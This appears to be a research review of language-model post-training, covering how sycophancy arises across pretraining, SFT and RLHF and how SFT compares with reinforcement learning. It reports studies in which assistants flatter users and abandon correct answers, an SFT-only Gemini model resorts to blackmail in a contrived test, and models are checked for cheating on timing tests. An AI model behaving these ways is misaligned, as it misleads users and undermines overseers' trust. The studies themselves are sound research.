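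Failure proves much less, because a model that fails all 64 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate as high as 4.6%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After 256 failures the limit is 1.2%, and after 1,024 it is 0.3%. No finite number of failures can bring it to zero. With enough attempts, a language model would write almost any solution by chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to practical numbers of attempts. A solution can therefore be called "previously unreachable" only relative to a given number of attempts.

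Training may also take far more samples than the test that came before it. R1-Zero's run included more than five million rollouts, enough to turn up behaviour that a test with 64 attempts per problem (pass@64) would miss. Such a test can make an existing ability look new. Before reinforcement learning, one of Qu's models, a version of Gemma with 1 billion parameters, solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, and afterwards it solved half of them. But Qu found that the untrained model had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once.

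## Which training stage gives an assistant its character and faults?

Sampling a model from before reinforcement learning many times can show whether it already had a skill, and researchers have started to ask whether an assistant's manners and faults were also there before that training. The usual view is that RLHF gives an assistant its character. A drawing that spread online in February 2023, which the RLHF Book reproduces, shows pretraining as a tentacled monster, SFT as a small human face on it, and RLHF as a smiley mask on a stick. On this view, RLHF also causes the faults, because a model rewarded for pleasing people will learn to flatter them. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a good test case because several groups have measured it at successive stages of training.

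### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. An assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also praised poems and arguments more when the user claimed to like them.

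The developers of all five assistants used human feedback, so Sharma's team looked for the cause in 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons Anthropic had collected for its first assistant. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also tended to choose truthful responses.

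The team then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it gave a persuasive, sycophantic response that agreed with the misconception a higher score than a bare correction. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe. Each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a similar reward model, so ordinary training would rarely produce anything as persuasive.

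Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes. Yet when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, two kinds of sycophancy declined. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it. Their evidence suggests that RLHF failed to remove an existing fault and made some forms of it worse.

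### How a reward amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen, using the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with it in a fraction $p$ of its answers before reinforcement learning. At the RLHF optimum, that fraction changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

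where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that agree, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and $Z$ is the usual normalising total. If the reward model gives every agreeing answer a score of 1 and every correction 0, and $\beta = 1$, a model that agreed 30% of the time will agree 54% of the time. A model that agreed only 1% of the time will reach 2.7%. A model that never agreed will not start.

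The average score can mislead, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers score −1, the other 10% score 5, and all corrections score 0. Agreeing answers average −0.4, which is worse than corrections, but training still raises their share from 30% to 87%. A reward model may therefore score the honest answer higher in most comparisons and still train a sycophantic policy.

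Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows why it is hard to blame one stage. The size of the increase depends on both the reward and the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

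OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its reinforcement learning combined several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

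Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. User approval was part of both the reward and the test, so the test was unlikely to reveal the problem. The problem differs from overoptimization because many users apparently did like the answers, at least at first.

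The episode is the best evidence from a widely used product that changing the rewards can make an assistant more sycophantic. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company reported no experiment that removed only the user ratings. OpenAI also said that another reward had been limiting sycophancy, so reinforcement learning can reduce the fault as well as increase it.

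### A second look at the preference data

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) rechecked three sets of human comparisons, including Anthropic's. Because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, they used a language model to grade both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points for Community Alignment, which collected comparisons in five countries. The gap was often largest when the user's claim was valid. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4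 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. Preferences for flattery therefore depend heavily on who makes the comparisons and what developers ask them to judge.

The Meta researchers did not train a model on these comparisons. They point out that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward even from a dataset in which most users are right.

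Researchers tested rewards from an AI judge. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write marking criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded not correcting users, even when they had the facts wrong. After 1,000 steps of GRPO with these criteria, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% after training with criteria that favoured the opposite values. When the team instead drew values at random, the effect went in either direction.

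Some sycophancy depends on the prompt as well as on training. Across 14 finished models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points.

### Three models, stage by stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each published stage of three open models, using three existing tests:

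- The pushback test records how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it.
- The opinion test records how often a model sides with views the user has stated. A score of 50% is neutral.
- The social test records how often a model giving advice comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

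The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses. "Preference" means the model after training on comparisons. "Final" means the released model, which for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had also been trained with RLVR.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
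| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training, and at least 85% of the final score. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points.

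These shares somewhat understate preference training's contribution, because a model that ignored the user's views would still score about 50% on the opinion test. If we count only the points above 50%, the lowest SFT share falls from 92% to 83% of the score after preference training, and from 85% to 68% of the final score. The final-score shares are for OLMo 3, whose score on this test rose by 11.7 points during RLVR, more than at any earlier stage. The cause of that rise is unclear, since RLVR does not train on people's comparisons.

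Some sycophancy was present before SFT. The base models gave in most often on the pushback test. SFT was clearly responsible for most of the increase in sycophancy only on the social test.

Yang's team also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that made the model more sycophantic when they strengthened it, although the effect was small in OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly the training examples activated this direction. SFT and preference examples activated it about equally on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four datasets that activated it most in each model all came from SFT. This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because in preference training a model learns from the contrast between two responses, so the number of examples is a poor measure of its influence. In all three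 families, the preferred responses also activated the direction more than the rejected ones.

The study is also limited because its three models learned from comparisons through DPO or a related method called APO, not through RLHF, although this isn't clear from its title. The results show that a model can become very sycophantic without RLHF, but not how much RLHF would have added to the sycophancy.

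### Believing a claim and giving in to an objection

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 model versions from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, nearly all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly from the model, which let them separate how far a user's claim moved the model from how firmly it had held its answer.

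Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong answer, B, a probability of 0.2. The right answer leads by $\log(0.6/0.2)$, or 1.1. If the user says "I think the answer is B" and this reduces the lead by 2, the model switches to B. After post-training, the probabilities might be 0.97 and 0.01, a lead of 4.6. The same reduction of 2 no longer changes the answer, although the user's claim has just as much influence. In the models tested, post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20. A low rate of changed answers can therefore result from a larger lead rather than from the user's claim having less influence.

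Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, as measured by the push. The base models also ranked sources sensibly, giving more weight to a professor's statement than to that of a stranger who was nearly always wrong. The released models kept almost the same order, agreeing with their base models in 196 of 200 comparisons between pairs of claims.

The tendency to give in when a user disagrees had a different origin. When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly gave up no more than a fifth of their correct answers. The released models gave up over half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. In OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the two families with published intermediate stages, the tendency was already present after SFT. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased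 it in OLMo 2.

Yao and colleagues treat the two behaviours separately, so they give no overall share to compare with Yang's 92%. Both studies found that much of the sycophancy is in place by the end of SFT and that later training can increase or reduce it. In both, DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer.

Yang's and Yao's teams seem to disagree about base models. Yang's team found that the Llama 3.1 base model, from which Tülu 3 was made, often abandoned correct answers under pushback, while Yao's team found that it usually kept them. The wording of the objections probably explains most of the difference. Yang's rebuttals could propose another answer and escalated to arguments and citations, whereas Yao's objection gave neither a reason nor an alternative. When the user in Yao's tests did name another answer, the base model switched to it about half the time.

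Both studies used small models. Yao's study also examined only the letter of the option the model chose, so its results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

### Gemini with only its supervised fine-tuning

Evidence from much larger models appeared in June 2026 in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*. The company's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, ran SFT on them with Gemini's own data, and compared the results with the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

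Some tests measured how often the models refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones or made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma. In another, the researchers asked the models to speed up a program and checked whether they cheated on the timing test. They also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and had another model look for bad behaviour. The SFT-only models and the production models behaved very similarly across the tests. The researchers had not expected this, and they concluded that SFT is a good stage at which to change how Gemini behaves.

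They warned against applying the result to other model families and said that it might change in future versions of Gemini. One reader of the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be ineffective, in which case the experiment would show little about what better training could do. Another asked how the models behaved before SFT. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT. The tests also concentrated on safety, so reinforcement learning may still change other parts of an assistant's character, such as the variety of its answers, which fell after RLHF in Kirk's experiments.

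### Why removing bad examples often fails

If SFT gives a model a bad habit, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. According to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a follow-up published on 14 June, this often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three habits of the SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash:

- It expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong.
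- It doubted that the year was really 2026 when asked to summarise recent documents.
- It resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

To find the source, the researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, which did not have these habits, and changed only the teacher model that wrote the answers. The student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Answers from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave results more like Olmo's. The distress, by contrast, declined when the prompts changed and depended little on the teacher.

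The team then tested which answers caused the confusion about dates and the blackmail. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers, Gemini's or Olmo's, mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same test on 540 prompts in which either model had role-played gave the same result for blackmail. Gemini's other answers were apparently enough to teach the student both habits, whereas Olmo's answers gave it a different example to follow. Even 89 Gemini answers, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase blackmail.

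The researchers have not identified what in the remaining answers passes on these habits. The student may generalise from milder examples of a habit to stronger ones, or it may infer what kind of assistant would have written all the answers and adopt that assistant's other habits. One comparison in the experiment is less informative than it looks, because the finished Olmo model may have avoided blackmail only because it was not capable enough to devise it.

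### Where the teacher got it

The teacher in this experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was a finished model that had been through reinforcement learning. A trait that a student picks up during SFT may therefore have started in the teacher's reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind notes that developers could deliberately train a trait into a teacher with reinforcement learning and pass it on through SFT.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which this seems to have happened by accident. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose. The reward used to train this personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing these words. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins. As training made the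 words more common in answers given under the Nerdy instructions, they also became more common in answers given without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion.

OpenAI also used answers generated during reinforcement learning as SFT data for later models, and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. SFT is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI traced the problem to the reward. But a researcher who tested GPT-5.5 after each training stage could well have found the habit after SFT and blamed the SFT data, even though the habit began with a reward used to train an earlier model.

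The same uncertainty affects the studies of open models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger commercial models, which had been through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the SFT data they examined. The commercial models' developers do not publish the details, so outsiders cannot trace the sycophancy further back. Demonstrations written by people, like most of those used for LIMA, would show more clearly what SFT adds by itself.

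## Is supervised fine-tuning still the dominant method?

Developers now combine SFT and reinforcement learning so closely that the two are hard to rank, and the answer depends on what "dominant" means. SFT is probably still the most widely used method, and nearly every published recipe for an assistant includes it. At the largest laboratories, however, reinforcement learning seems to take far more computing time than SFT.

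The number of developers who use SFT is hard to establish. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) calls SFT the most widely used post-training method but gives no figure. Jiang and colleagues surveyed papers from 2023 to 2025 and found a rapid shift towards combining SFT with reinforcement learning. But a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its old support tickets has little reason to write a paper about it, so published research probably understates how many developers use SFT alone.

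### From Llama 2 to Tülu 3

According to Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2, many of the project's researchers initially preferred demonstrations because they give a signal for every token. The team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, collected more than a million human comparisons, and eventually credited RLHF with much of the model's skill at writing. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model trained with SFT learns from the poor writers as well as the good ones. Annotators agree more often about which of two answers is better.

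However, much of what Meta called RLHF was close to SFT. Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version of the model and added PPO for the fifth. Its experience was also not a controlled experiment, and it is better evidence for collecting comparisons than for any particular reinforcement learning algorithm.

In 2024, Meta dropped PPO for Llama 3 and ran six rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. It explained that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. At least in Meta's case, this directly supports the view that developers stay with SFT and similar methods because they are stable. But Meta still collected new human comparisons in every round, so it had not gone back to imitation alone.

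Four months later, the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, which added a stage of RLVR after SFT and DPO. In this stage, a program checked whether the model had answered mathematics problems correctly and followed precise instructions, such as a word limit. DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of training central in January 2025. Reinforcement learning was still not simple to run, but long runs became worthwhile because the reward was harder to exploit.

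### Specialists merged into one model

Lambert (2026) writes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that post-training recipes have changed more in the past year than in the previous three. The newest type began with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Xiaomi first used SFT to produce a shared starting model, then trained copies of it as specialists in different fields, using further SFT and reinforcement learning for each. Finally, a single student model learned from all the specialists through on-policy distillation. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use this method.

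The alternative is to train one model on each skill in turn. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon did this in eight stages, starting from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter base model. The paper notes that the order of the stages does not protect earlier gains, because every stage changes the same parameters. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, fell from 67.8% after the stage that trained this skill to 65.6% at the end. Its score on another coding test rose over the same period, so the interference was mild. Chang's team did not try merging specialists, so they cannot say which approach is better.

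| Recipe | Year | Order of training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | SFT, then PPO with a reward model |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | SFT, rejection sampling, then PPO |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, then RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | SFT, RLVR, SFT on selected answers, then reinforcement learning with mixed rewards |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 2026 | SFT, specialists trained by SFT and reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation |
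| Rufus-Air | 2026 | SFT, six stages of reinforcement learning with checkers or model judges, then RLHF |

All seven recipes include SFT, but the amount of data has grown greatly. InstructGPT used about 13,000 demonstrations, most of them short. Rufus-Air's SFT data contains 9 million examples, with 27 billion tokens that count towards the loss. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model that works in a command line, went through two stages of SFT to prepare it for reinforcement learning. These stages used more than 290 billion tokens, about as many as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.

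### Can a recipe leave SFT out?

DeepSeek left SFT out of R1-Zero, which was a poor assistant, and put it back for R1.

*Vela* (2026) describes a more direct test. Its developers used records of user behaviour for SFT on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, then ran the same reinforcement learning on the original and fine-tuned versions. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned version scored 66.2 on the project's own benchmark and the original scored 58.5. On both benchmarks in the experiment, the model scored lower with reinforcement learning alone than with SFT alone, and highest with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs were small, with 2,000 tasks for one benchmark and 2,330 examples for the other, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

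Some projects skip SFT successfully because an earlier developer has already done it. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports training with "no supervised stage and no KL penalty". Reinforcement learning on software tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. A model that starts out solving 87% of difficult software problems is very unlikely to have come straight from pretraining. The result therefore shows that teaching a new skill doesn't always require new demonstrations, but it doesn't show that an assistant can be built without any.

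Chang and colleagues argue that SFT does much more than prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Before any reinforcement learning, their SFT model outscored the official GLM-4.5-Air, which another team had made from the same base model and trained with reinforcement learning. It led by 5.3 points on IFEval, 24.2 on IFBench (a harder test of following instructions), and 6.6 and 3.5 on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, but trailed by 5.7 on science questions.

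This comparison is less favourable to imitation than it looks. Chang's team took all the demonstrations from 17 public datasets, and many of the answers were written by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. SFT was therefore passing on the results of other developers' reinforcement learning, much as the habits of Gemini's teacher passed to its students in Google DeepMind's experiments. A developer today can achieve a lot with SFT alone, but largely because others have already done the reinforcement learning.

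### Which method takes more computation?

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computation as its pretraining. Lambert has compiled figures for three later models in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour).

| Model | Pretraining (million GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (million GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | About 5% |
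| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 | About 7.1 | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 | About 0.44 | About 4 times |

The last row is partly an estimate, because Thinking Machines reported how long pretraining took but not how many processors it used. Inkling's ratio is high in large part because its pretraining used little compute. Its reinforcement learning took only about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's improvement to "more efficient pre-training" as well as to a large reinforcement learning run.

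GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a processor can work on thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its rollouts one token at a time, and processors spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If processors reached, for example, 40% of their maximum speed in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, Beam's ratio of 1.7 in GPU-hours would be only 0.43 in operations performed. GPU-hours are still the more relevant measure for a developer's budget, because an hour on a processor costs the same whether it is calculating or waiting.

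Rollouts take even more computation when tasks are long. In his Cornell talk, Lambert shows Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. Models that grade answers and systems that monitor training use further computation.

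The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI use their computing power. In Lambert's reproduction of its chart, pretraining falls from 67% of the two companies' combined total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. These figures are uncertain because they come from outside the companies and reached Lambert through a news site, and the later quarters are estimates. The post-training category also includes SFT, although judging by the figures for Beam and Inkling, reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of it.

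None of these figures compares reinforcement learning directly with SFT, but the Rufus-Air project does, and there SFT used more compute. It ran for about 13 days on 64 machines with eight GPUs each, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than all of R1's reinforcement learning. Each of the reinforcement learning stages used between 8 and 32 machines. Chang and colleagues say SFT used the most compute of the stages they can account for, so the total for the other seven is somewhat uncertain. A team with a modest budget can thus still use most of its compute for SFT, while Reflection used more for Beam's reinforcement learning than for its pretraining.

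The boundary between SFT and pretraining has also become less clear. Many developers now have a mid-training stage, in which the model trains on selected web text and worked examples of reasoning. Lambert says this stage overlaps strongly with SFT and doubts that base models with hardly any reasoning ability still exist. SFT's share of the computation therefore depends partly on what a developer counts as SFT.

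### What customers can use

Most developers adapt a finished model to their own work, often through a cloud service, and never train a base model themselves. These services have long let customers upload example answers for SFT, but they added reinforcement learning more recently.

Microsoft announced reinforcement fine-tuning for OpenAI's o4-mini at its 2025 developer conference. The service became generally available that September, and Muralidharan (2025), in *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*, says that customers can get meaningful results from as few as 100 samples. Customers need a grader, which can be a short Python program, but not a perfect answer to each prompt. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) added three versions of GPT-4.1 as graders and offered lower per-token prices to customers who let Microsoft choose the training region from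 a wider set. By May, Microsoft was also offering reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, but only to approved customers.

Companies that want to run the training themselves have tools for it too. *GRPO fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Waters, 2026) shows developers how to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to call software tools correctly, using a program to check the calls. Thinking Machines sells a training service called Tinker, which the Nemotron experiment used to train a small add-on for each of five kinds of task.

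Reinforcement learning is therefore no longer restricted to large laboratories, but it has costs that SFT does not. A customer pays for many answers to each prompt, and often for a model to grade them. Chang and colleagues sampled between 5 and 64 answers per prompt. For the software tasks, each attempt also needed its own isolated virtual machine, and the service that ran these cost about $10,000 a month. For the search tasks, the model made about 100 tool calls per question. At list prices, one pass through a search benchmark of 1,266 questions would cost a few hundred dollars, not including processors.

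### When reinforcement learning pays after SFT

Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, published in August 2026, found that a low score after SFT was not enough by itself to make reinforcement learning with GRPO worthwhile. The finding comes from a controlled comparison on a public dataset, using tasks that require structured output.

One likely reason is that GRPO gets no signal from problems that the model always fails or always solves. In two stages, Chang and colleagues therefore dropped problems that the model already solved more than 80% of the time, and in most stages they dropped those it never solved.

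*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) examines this problem in medicine. If the demonstrations cover a task well, SFT may leave reinforcement learning little to improve. To study poor coverage, the researchers removed many of the high-risk cases from the SFT data for a diagnostic task. The resulting model did well on average but was weak on rare, dangerous cases. Even if the model still sometimes responds correctly in these cases, reinforcement learning may not reinforce the missing behaviour. If high-risk cases make up 2% of the prompts, for example, the average reward can rise a good deal without any improvement on them. Adding the missing demonstrations may be simpler.

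The type of task also matters. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) compared the two methods on an already post-trained Nemotron model. The tests covered simulated customer service (Tau2Bench), multi-turn tool calling (BFCL) and mostly single-turn business tasks (CRM Bench).

| Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2Bench | 68.64 | 70.04 | 69.41 |
| BFCL, several turns | 54.12 | 53.25 | 59.50 |
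| CRM Bench | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Salesforce chose reinforcement learning because its customers' work usually takes several turns. The evidence for this reasoning is mixed, since Tau2Bench conversations also take several turns and SFT did slightly better there. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and Salesforce's researchers say the result could differ for a model that had not.

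On long tasks, reinforcement learning can teach habits that a customer might not think to demonstrate. In the Nemotron experiment, the original model often acted before it had found the information it needed. On a test of office automation, it opened neither the inbox nor Slack in 74.3% of tasks. After reinforcement learning on tool use, that share fell to 41.2%. The rewards for these tasks came from automatic checks or marking criteria, not from people's comparisons.

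### How much human preference is left?

Reinforcement learning has grown mainly through rewards that don't require people to compare answers. For reasoning and agent work, Verma says that developers often skip preference training entirely. In the Rufus-Air recipe, only the last of seven reinforcement learning stages uses a reward model trained on preferences:

| Stage | Source of the reward | Change on one target test |
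|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Checker | Science questions (GPQA): 68.2 → 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests | LiveCodeBench: 68.6 → 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Model judge with marking criteria | Multi-challenge: 31.1 → 55.8 |
| General agent | Rule-based checks | Simulated retail service: 74.0 → 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Tests | SWE-bench Verified: 65.6 → 67.8 |
| Search agent | Model judge | BrowseComp: 34.2 → 37.2 |
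| RLHF | Learned reward model | Creative writing: 38.6 → 53.0 |

The RLHF stage was meant to address two problems. The model's answers had grown longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had checked them for harmful or incoherent content. Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic's crowdworkers had produced for its 2022 assistant. They scored the model's new answers with an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and added a penalty for length. They hired no labellers and did not train on the crowdworkers' choices.

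The stage raised the model's win rate on difficult open-ended prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, while the other benchmarks the team monitored during the stage moved by no more than 1.3 points. But Claude Sonnet 4 judged these tests, so the improvement reflects another model's judgments. The model still trailed the official GLM-4.5-Air in creative writing, 53.0% to 60.3%.

Training against the reward model also remained easy to get wrong. When the team took prompts from a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They ran this stage last to limit how long the policy could exploit the reward model. DeepSeek had similarly used preference rewards only near the end of R1's training.

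Human judgement still shapes this process, but less directly. Humans and AI models both labelled the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2, so people's past choices still influence its scores. AI models can also make the comparisons themselves, as GPT-4o did for Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-V3 did for R1's helpfulness reward. Lambert says that modern reinforcement learning relies heavily on model graders wherever a program cannot check the answer. Some human work has moved from comparing answers to designing tasks. Experts working for the data company Surge AI, for example, built the five sets of tasks for the Nemotron experiment.

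Commercial assistants may still receive more direct human feedback than open recipes suggest. OpenAI was using ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward in 2025, when the GPT-4o update went wrong. Chang's team avoided new labels partly so that others could reproduce the recipe, but a company that receives ratings from its users every day has much less reason to do without new labels.
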